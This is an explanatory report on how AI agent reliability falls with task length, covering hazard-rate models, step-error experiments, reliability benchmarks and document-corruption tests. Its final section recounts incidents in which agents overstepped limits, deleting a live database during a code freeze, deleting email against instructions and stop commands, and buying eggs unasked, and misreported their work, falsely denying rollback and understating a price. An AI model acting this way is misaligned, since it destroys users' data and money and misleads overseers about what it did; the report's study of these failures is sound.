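METR has timed people on a large set of mostly software tasks and run agents on the same tasks. The longer a task takes people, the less often agents succeed. To explain this, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that each agent has a roughly constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If so, the agent has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does, equal to its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its success rate again follows pⁿ, with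 n counting minutes of human work instead of steps.

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of doing one day's work correctly has a 25% chance of doing two days' work correctly. The task length an agent can complete with success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the length it can complete with a 50% success rate. This multiplier is about a third for 80% success, a seventh for 90%, and a seventieth for 99%. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would be 99% reliable only on jobs of a few minutes.

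The fit to METR's data was fair. The best agent at the time, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, compared with the 19 the rule predicts. Ord saw this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He had not formally compared his curve with others. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that a similar exponential curve also did well on Project Euler's mathematical programming puzzles, where it ranked models much as METR's method did and gave horizons of a similar size.

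People's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would reduce that to less than 1% at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord thought people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but he also pointed out that the data combined people of different ability, which can also make the average success rate fall more slowly.

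### A falling hazard rate

The next simplest curve in the study of failure times is the Weibull curve, in which the chance of having survived to time t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes over time. When k = 1, the hazard is constant, which gives Ord's curve. The hazard rises when k is above 1, as it does for an ageing machine, and falls when k is below 1, so the risk of failure is highest at the start.

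In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and found k below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the result in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and withdrew his earlier hypothesis. He estimated k at around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazards overall, but k had hardly changed.

The two curves differ little near the 50% horizon but substantially away from it. The table compares them for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours.

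| Human time for the task | Chance of success, constant hazard | Chance of success, Weibull with k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 85% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 32% |
| 40 hours | 3% | 12% |

Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard makes an agent more reliable on long tasks but less reliable on short ones. This agent would reach 99% reliability on tasks of about seven minutes with a constant hazard, but only on tasks of about one minute with a falling hazard (k = 0.7).

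Nobody knows which figure is more accurate. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what the log-logistic predicts. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says that present benchmarks cannot yield a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Users who need an agent to be right 99 times out of 100 therefore can't work out a safe task length from a published 50% horizon.

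### Hard tasks or bad luck?

A falling hazard curve can come from agents whose individual hazard never falls, so the curve by itself doesn't show that agents tend to keep going once they are past a difficult beginning.

An agent's hazard can appear to fall over time even when it is constant within every task. If half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 32 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of two hours, the agent completes 73% of two-hour tasks, 58% of four-hour tasks and 45% of eight-hour tasks. With a single constant hazard, 73% at two hours would mean 53% at four and 28% at eight. A Weibull curve fitted to the mixed results would have a k below 1, which could be misread as the hazard falling as the work goes on. The pattern appears because the agent fails most of the hard tasks, so its successes on long tasks are nearly all on easy ones.

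Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that any Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from tasks with constant hazards of different sizes, or even from tasks in which the hazard rises. More data of the same kind would not settle which explanation is right, because a horizon curve doesn't show how one task would have gone at a different length.

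Running the agent twice on the same task helps show whether the hazard changes during a task. In the example, the agent succeeds both times on 58% of two-hour tasks, the same share as it completes in a single run on four-hour tasks. These rates match because the hazard is constant within each task, so two two-hour runs carry the same total risk of failure as one four-hour run, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, the second half of a four-hour run is riskier than a fresh start, so two short successes are more common than one long one. If the hazard falls, they are less common.

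When Zhao applied this idea to METR's records, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the earlier of METR's two data releases, the results for all five leading models pointed to a rising hazard. In the later release, nine of the ten leading models leaned the same way in the main analysis, but none of the ten clearly did when Zhao included only tasks that people had been timed completing. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task continued for two more hours. Zhao could not verify any of these assumptions from the data.

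A rising k might also mean only that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Ord's later post is still right that assuming a constant hazard underestimates success on long tasks. The evidence doesn't yet support its title, though, because nobody has shown that the hazard falls within a task. To find out, researchers would need to run the same task at several lengths.

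Sensible limits on an agent depend a good deal on whether its failures concentrate on particular tasks or spread evenly. If an agent always fails at one kind of job and always succeeds at another, it makes sense to limit which jobs it gets. For example, if tests show that it succeeds at expense claims but fails at contracts, its owner can assign it only the claims. Shorter runs would offer little protection in this case, and a second attempt at a contract would fail like the first.

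If an agent's failures are random, forbidding certain tasks won't make it safe, because every task carries some risk and longer tasks carry more. In that case, it makes sense to limit how long the agent runs, check its work at intervals and compare several attempts at the same task.

Real agents seem to need both kinds of limit. METR found that on tasks close to the horizon of GPT-5, a model from 2025, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The effect of length also depends on the kind of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from less than five minutes to more than two hours. The average score, which included partial credit for completed subtasks, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering,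 but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A single cap on task length would be too loose for software engineering or needlessly strict for document processing. However, setting limits by type of work helps only if people can tell beforehand which jobs are hard.

### Experiments that count the steps

Horizon data don't show what happens from one step to the next, but controlled experiments can measure this directly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task so simple that a model could hardly fail through ignorance or bad planning. The prompt contained a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the researchers supplied a word, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

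Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of making no mistakes by turn 15. With a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69, so the model's accuracy must have been below 99% from the start or fallen below it later.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns in the prompt. When they made every earlier answer correct, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the prompt was itself a problem. Very large models had almost no trouble with length. When the researchers inserted wrong answers, the more they inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for the very large models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely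 way, and that the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

This effect matters for agents because an early mistake can stay in the prompt for the rest of the task. It makes imperfect runs worse, but it does not change the chance of a perfect run, since a run stops being perfect at the first mistake. A task that could have succeeded despite one mistake may end up with ten, and the errors come in clusters rather than independently.

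In this experiment, the effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before they answer. They were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were wrong as when they were all right. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers, or because the program deleted the old reasoning between turns. Telling non-reasoning models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns from the prompt reduced it.

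Reasoning also lengthened the task a model could do in one go. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, could not reliably add up more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 10,000 additions and Claude about one in 1,900, a difference nobody would notice on a short sum.

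Small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. If p is the accuracy per step, the chance of finishing without an error falls to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5%, 693 at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. Each improvement would look trivial on a test of single questions. Sinha and colleagues conclude that such tests can make progress seem to slow down when the length of feasible tasks is growing fast. Their own task is artificial, though, and they say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long tasks in the real world.

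In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) reports less encouraging results from 10,664 runs by nine models on four types of task. Three involved tracking account balances, following a variable through a series of assignments, and editing a string of characters. In the fourth, the agent followed a hidden chain by using a tool to inspect one link at a time, so it could not plan the route in advance. Mittal compared three shapes of decline for each of the 36 combinations of model and task type. Geometric decline, pⁿ, fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success held up until the task reached some length and then dropped sharply.

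The hidden chain was the hardest. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when it had two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it had sixteen. One small model did better at sixteen links than at four, which suggests that the number of trials was low. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old or small by the standards of late 2026, so their failures on long chains are weak evidence of how far the best current agents can get.

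Mittal also found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last, and took this as a sign of a rising hazard, which would contradict the constant rate that the geometric law needs. But the hazard rate concerns only runs that are still on track, while the average includes runs that had already gone wrong, and Mittal notes that agents rarely recovered from a first error. Average accuracy could therefore have fallen because more runs were off track by the end, even if the hazard rate stayed constant. The good fit of pⁿ is also limited evidence for a constant rate, because Mittal compared it only with a straight line and a sudden drop, not with a Weibull curve, which allows the rate to change.

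In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on long, repetitive prediction tasks dropped suddenly, typically after 10 to 300 items, although the models could take in far longer texts. pⁿ cannot explain such a sudden drop. The researchers argue that errors at different positions affect one another.

What developers should do about this is less clear. Sinha and colleagues got better results by deleting earlier turns, but when Mittal shortened the record of earlier steps, success fell faster. The two results may be compatible. A record full of wrong answers does harm, but an agent also needs some of its earlier work, and a program that cuts the record by length can't tell which parts the agent needs.

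### What the arithmetic proves about long tasks

If an agent has a fixed chance at each step of making a mistake that nobody can repair, it will probably fail at a long enough task. Reducing that chance lets the agent handle longer tasks but does not remove the limit. This follows mathematically, whether or not the agent has goals of its own.

How many steps an agent can take before it becomes unreliable depends on its error rate. An agent that gets 99.99% of steps right can go a hundred times further than one that gets 99% right, for the same chance of finishing without an error. This arithmetic does not prove that agents fail at long tasks because of their length, since long tasks also tend to be harder. A fixed cap of, say, 50 steps would therefore have little basis unless someone had measured the particular agent's error rate on that kind of work, and it would need revising with each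 new model.

Still, better models do not guarantee fewer failures, because people respond by giving them longer tasks. An agent that errs once in 100 steps has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task without an error, the same chance that an agent that errs once in 1,000 steps has on a 1,000-step task. The rapid growth in day-long requests to Codex suggests that people are indeed assigning longer tasks as models improve. If task length keeps pace with accuracy, runs will fail about as often as before, and each failed run will leave more work to sort through.

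People also fail more often at longer tasks, so the arithmetic alone doesn't justify replacing an agent with a person. It better supports checking the work along the way, provided the checks catch mistakes. If a check at step 50 of a 100-step task finds and repairs every error so far, only the last 50 steps can spoil the result, and the chance of success at 99% accuracy per step rises from 37% to 61%. If the last such check comes at step 90, the chance is 90%. A busy person may not catch that much, however. A check also has to come while repair is still possible, so the best place for one is just before an action that nobody can undo, such as paying a non-refundable fare, even if that action comes early in the task.

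## How reliable are AI agents now?

How much supervision an agent needs depends on how often it fails and whether people can predict when it will fail. Developers usually publish only the share of test tasks the agent completed. Two agents with the same score can need very different amounts of supervision if one's failures are easier to predict.

### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose two agents each rebook 90% of cancelled trips correctly. The predictable agent fails on every trip that involves two airlines, which is one trip in ten, and on no others. The erratic agent fails on one trip in ten at random. Sending two-airline trips to a person would prevent all of the predictable agent's failures, but catching the erratic agent's failures would require someone to check every booking it made.

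Testers can tell the two agents apart by running each task several times. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all k runs succeed. With five runs per task, the predictable agent scores 90% on both measures. The erratic agent has a pass@5 of 99.999% (1 − 0.1⁵) but a pass^5 of only 59% (0.9⁵). The pass^5 calculation is the same as for a long chain of steps, except that k counts runs of a whole task.

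Random failure does little harm when people can easily recognise a good result. A programmer with a dependable automatic test can run an agent until the code passes, so the relevant figure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A traveller can't let an agent buy five tickets and then keep only the right one, so a booking agent needs a high pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. An airline's customer-service agent also needs a high pass^k, because two customers with the same claim should get the same answer.

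Repeated attempts improve reliability less if they share a weakness. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents that used the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates the chance that they all fail.

### Reliability over 24 months of new models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure aspects of reliability that an average leaves out. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve measures for them. Two of the team, Narayanan and Kapoor, are the goal sceptics who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, so the results fit a view they already held.

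They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

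Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, introduced tool failures with a 20% probability, and changed the format of the data to measure how much accuracy fell. After each task, it asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

| Dimension | What the measures cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four measures) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same | Outcomes and costs varied a good deal. Agents chose similar actions but changed the order |
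| Robustness (three measures) | How accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently | Most models coped well with failures and new formats, but rewording still caused many of them trouble |
| Predictability (three measures) | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines the two | Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved in customer service but not on GAIA |
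| Safety (two measures) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the tendency to report higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An erratic agent that books 90% of trips correctly could report 90% confidence for every trip and be perfectly calibrated, but its owner would still not know which bookings to check.

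If an agent were reliably more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong, it could work alone on the jobs it was surest of and pass the rest to a person. On the GAIA benchmark, some of the newest models were worse than older ones at telling these tasks apart. An agent's stated confidence is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to let it do open-ended work alone.

Low consistency means that agents that can solve a task often don't solve it on every run. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome was the same every time. Counting repeated failure as consistent may partly explain why small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. The researchers attribute this to large models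 having more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more.

In customer service, the team checked four rules: make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify the customer's identity, and resist attempts to get round company policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, but Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the results, treats the rare severe ones as a critical obstacle to using agents where mistakes have serious consequences.

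Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The small overall rise is partly due to what Rabanser and colleagues chose to average. They left out safety, which improved, and included resistance to tool failures and format changes, where most models were already near the maximum.

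Reporting safety separately makes sense. An agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the other 1% would score 0.99 on safety, and including that score would make the average look better. The finding of slow progress applies mainly to consistency and discrimination, so it would be wrong to conclude that agents have become no safer.

The study has other limits. Its two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what people ask agents to do, and in a set of 26 tasks, a single task shifts the result by nearly four percentage points. The team ran each set with only one program around the model and did not test products such as Codex or Claude Code. A language model judged whether agents had broken the rules, and it can make mistakes. Where possible, the team turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's output, which may have made agents look more consistent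 than they are in ordinary use. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all older than the leading models of late 2026.

### Would a more capable agent be reliable anyway?

Greater capability will guarantee reliability only if agents become perfectly accurate. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can correctly report complete certainty, but they reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Until accuracy is perfect, two models with the same accuracy can still differ in whether they fail predictably or erratically.

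The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its pass^k is between aᵏ and a. The lower bound is the score of an agent that is equally likely to fail on every task. At 90% accuracy, pass^5 could be anywhere from 59% to 90%. At 99% accuracy, it must be between 95% and 99%, so measuring consistency separately adds little for someone who plans to run a task five times.

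However, accuracy on a test does not guarantee any such minimum for the other parts of reliability. An agent could score 99% on the original wording of the tasks and much less when a user phrases them differently. Accuracy also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. An agent that misfiles one document in a hundred is much safer than one that deletes one in a hundred. Scale matters too. If an airline's agent handles 10,000 claims a day with 99% accuracy, it still gets 100 of them wrong each day.

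Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, add that a claim of reliability holds only for a stated kind of failure, under stated conditions, and for the exact system tested. When a company changes the model, the instructions or the tools, it has to test the affected parts again. A new model may be more capable on average, but the old model's clean record at a particular job doesn't transfer to it. Anyone who widens an agent's permissions because of good past performance should therefore check that its model, instructions and tools haven't changed.

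### Damage to documents

A pass rate can also miss damage that builds up while the work appears to be going well. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured such damage by simulating a user who gives a model one editing job after another without checking the results. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python programming.

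To avoid paying experts to mark every result, the three Microsoft researchers paired each job with its reverse. In one example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then, in a fresh session, merges the files in date order. A perfect editor would reproduce the original document. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that compares the two versions by content and ignores layout. The score falls sharply if 200 grams of butter in a recipe becomes 800, but does not change if the amount is written as 0.2 kilograms.

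After ten such round trips, or 20 jobs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept 81% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 had kept 73% and GPT-5.4 just under 72%. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* gives the loss for strong models as roughly 19% to 34%, and for Python as less than 1% on average. Laban and colleagues counted a model as ready for a field if it kept at least 98% of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models, was ready in 11 of the 52 fields.

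In individual runs, a model would usually return a document almost intact for several rounds, then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. These sudden losses accounted for about 80% of the damage, although the averages make the decline look gradual. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one sudden loss in 38% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 55%.

Early results did not predict later ones well. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both kept about 91% of the content after two jobs, but after 20 jobs GPT-5 kept 48% and Kimi K2.5 kept 64%. A user who checked the first few results closely and then checked less carefully could easily miss the worst damage, especially with leading models. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while leading models mostly altered it, and a wrong figure in a ledger is harder to notice than a missing page.

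When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, the models' scores after 20 jobs fell by an average of six points, even though a program can change one line and leave the rest of a file alone. GPT-5.4's score fell by only three. The researchers point out that their agent program was basic, so this result doesn't show how a well-designed commercial product would do.

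In its later note, Microsoft calls the benchmark a stress test and emphasizes that it did not measure whether users got what they wanted. Many working systems check their own output or involve a person, which can reduce the damage. Microsoft sells AI tools for office work and has an interest in playing down the results, but the points are fair. Few people ask an AI to split and reassemble the same document ten times without looking at it.

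In other ways the test was easier than real work. Its documents were short, and with longer ones of 10,000 tokens (several thousand words), GPT-5.4 kept only 60%. But models are improving quickly. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT-5.4, kept less than 15%. The leading models of late 2026 probably do less damage than those in the paper, though how much less is unclear. An agent's owner can guard against silent damage by keeping the original and forbidding the agent to overwrite it.

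### Rapid gains on long tasks

The length of task that agents can handle has grown very fast. In 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025). In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14 and a half hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour and 3 minutes.

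By these figures, the 50% horizon grew about sixfold in half a year, while the 80% horizon grew about two and a half times. The comparison is rough because METR revised its set of tasks in between. But it suggests that people who can tolerate only one failure in five gained much less than they would expect from the growth in the better-known 50% horizon.

The longest horizons are also very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model could already do nearly all the tasks, and that the human times for the longest ones are often guesses. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor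 of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the fast growth is much better established than any single horizon.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on some abilities, but models were weaker at work that needs judgment. METR staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI systems useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had improved on that kind of task from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

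Work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, covers how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved checking on a model's training but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs models. An owner who saw only a single average would have little idea which of these jobs to give the agent.

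Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work. The estimates imply horizons of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and nine from Google's. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. These are one commentator's calculations, and impossible tasks in the data would shorten an 80% horizon, just as faulty tasks would make a 99% horizon unreliable. But impossible tasks would have to be common to explain all of such a large gap.

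The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. It tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, roughly twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Despite this large gain in about a year, a client who accepted every project without checking the work would still get results below the professional's standard more than half the time.

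Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

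An agent can therefore score more than 80% without finishing a piece of work to the standard its employer wants. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a particular problem for reliability because it makes an agent a poor judge of whether its work needs correcting.

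### Which claims from 2025 are out of date?

In October 2025, AI agents failed at nearly all real paid work. They now finish 41% of freelance projects to a professional standard, and they can handle software tasks that take a person several hours. Arguments for limits that rely on the earlier failure rate, or on agents being unable to do such software tasks, no longer hold. Those that rely on the 41% figure may not hold much longer.

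On the Princeton tests, newer models were considerably less overconfident and broke the rules they were given considerably less often, so complaints about these problems also need updating. Both problems remain, and the tests covered ordinary mistakes, not attempts by an attacker to make an agent misbehave.

A high average success rate still doesn't make an agent dependable. Models released as late as mid-2026 gave different results on repeated runs of the same task, and on open-ended work they were not getting better at telling their failures from successes. The warning that success at programming doesn't carry over to other work has also held up. It fits the damage to documents outside Python, the weaker results on tasks that need judgment, and the gap between Epoch's benchmark index and Epoch's own work.

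It is less clear whether the leading models of December 2026 are more consistent. Their higher accuracy should raise pass^k somewhat, since an agent that rarely fails has fewer chances to be inconsistent. To find out how much, researchers would need to run the newest agents repeatedly on the same real tasks and publish the share of tasks on which every run succeeded. A company can run this test on its own work before it lets an agent act unsupervised, and the result would be more useful to it than any published average.

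## What harm do users suffer when an agent oversteps or errs?

An agent can harm users by making an ordinary error while doing what they asked, or by going beyond its authorization scope, the set of actions the user has permitted it to take. Users can lose data, pay for things they didn't want, have private information disclosed, or spend hours finding and undoing what the agent did. An agent's success rate doesn't measure how severe these harms are. A chatbot's wrong answer does damage only if somebody believes it and acts on it, so a person always has a chance to notice the mistake first, whereas an agent can act on its mistake directly.

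### Lost data

A chatbot can only suggest a command that would erase a database, but Replit's agent was connected to one and could run the command. Replit's service lets people build software by describing it in ordinary language, which is known as vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was using it to build an app.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reconstructs the events from Lemkin's posts. On 18 July, he complained that Replit was covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and then he found that his live database was gone. SaaStr says the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. After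 some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that destroyed the live data.

The agent then wrote that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway on 19 July and got his data back. Replit's quick-start guide already described the feature, according to The Stack. The agent also wrote that it had panicked (Fortune, 2025), but this is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates an explanation of its conduct in the same way as any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

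The model's errors were the destructive commands and the false statement about recovery, but its access to live data was a separate problem. Replit used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, so an agent meant to build and test could write to real records. The freeze was only an instruction, which the software did not enforce. With a separate test database, the same commands would have destroyed only test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode for planning without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

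Lemkin was lucky that a saved version survived. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 case in which an agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the live database of a company, PocketOS, and the backup stored on the same volume.

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, although she had told it to wait. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a person's inbox and calendar. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explains that she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but had added "don't action until I tell you to." These instructions had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, so she tried them on her real one.

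The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a long session nears the limit, the program replaces its record with a summary. Yue said her instruction was lost at that point. The agent began running commands to delete everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. She asked from her phone what it was doing, then told it to stop three times over the next three minutes, but the commands continued. She ran to the computer that hosted the agent and shut down its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were lost, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

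Yue's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. She had removed all the "be proactive" lines she could find from the agent's standing instructions, but wrote that she might have missed some. Losing an old instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she sent new ones. Perhaps the program did not pass her messages to the model while it was working. It is clearer that the agent's access was a problem, because it could delete email throughout and the only safeguard was a sentence in its prompt. If she had let it read messages but not delete them, she would have lost no email even when that sentence was lost. The same failure in a chatbot could only have produced a list, because a chatbot can't delete email.

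Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the case with an openly available model, gpt-oss-120b. They asked the agent to suggest emails to delete from a mailbox, but to wait for instructions before acting. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. A scripted message then prompted it to continue, without authorising any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

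Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the constraint. The agent deleted email in 37% of the sessions where the constraint was lost and 8% of those where it was kept. These figures are rough, because the 100 sessions combined 20 random starting points with five ways of saying "continue", but they support Yue's account of the cause. Repeating an instruction is only a partial remedy, since the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when Wang and colleagues restated the constraint straight after compaction.

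Compaction tends to preserve the task and lose the limits on it, because the summaries are meant to keep the work going. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as specifications of what to build. In one setting that Wang and colleagues tested, about 90% of constraints survived when the session was 10,000 tokens long, and the share fell as sessions grew towards 100,000. Weeks of success on a small inbox were therefore poor evidence of how the agent would handle a large one. The researchers found that extracting the user's constraints and attaching them to every summary preserved more than 90% of them.

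### Unwanted purchases and messages

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, tested Operator, an early OpenAI agent with its own web browser (*I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life*, The Washington Post, 2025). He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, and gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to another service, Instacart, and he walked away from his computer.

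A few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase afterwards and gave the price as $19.68.

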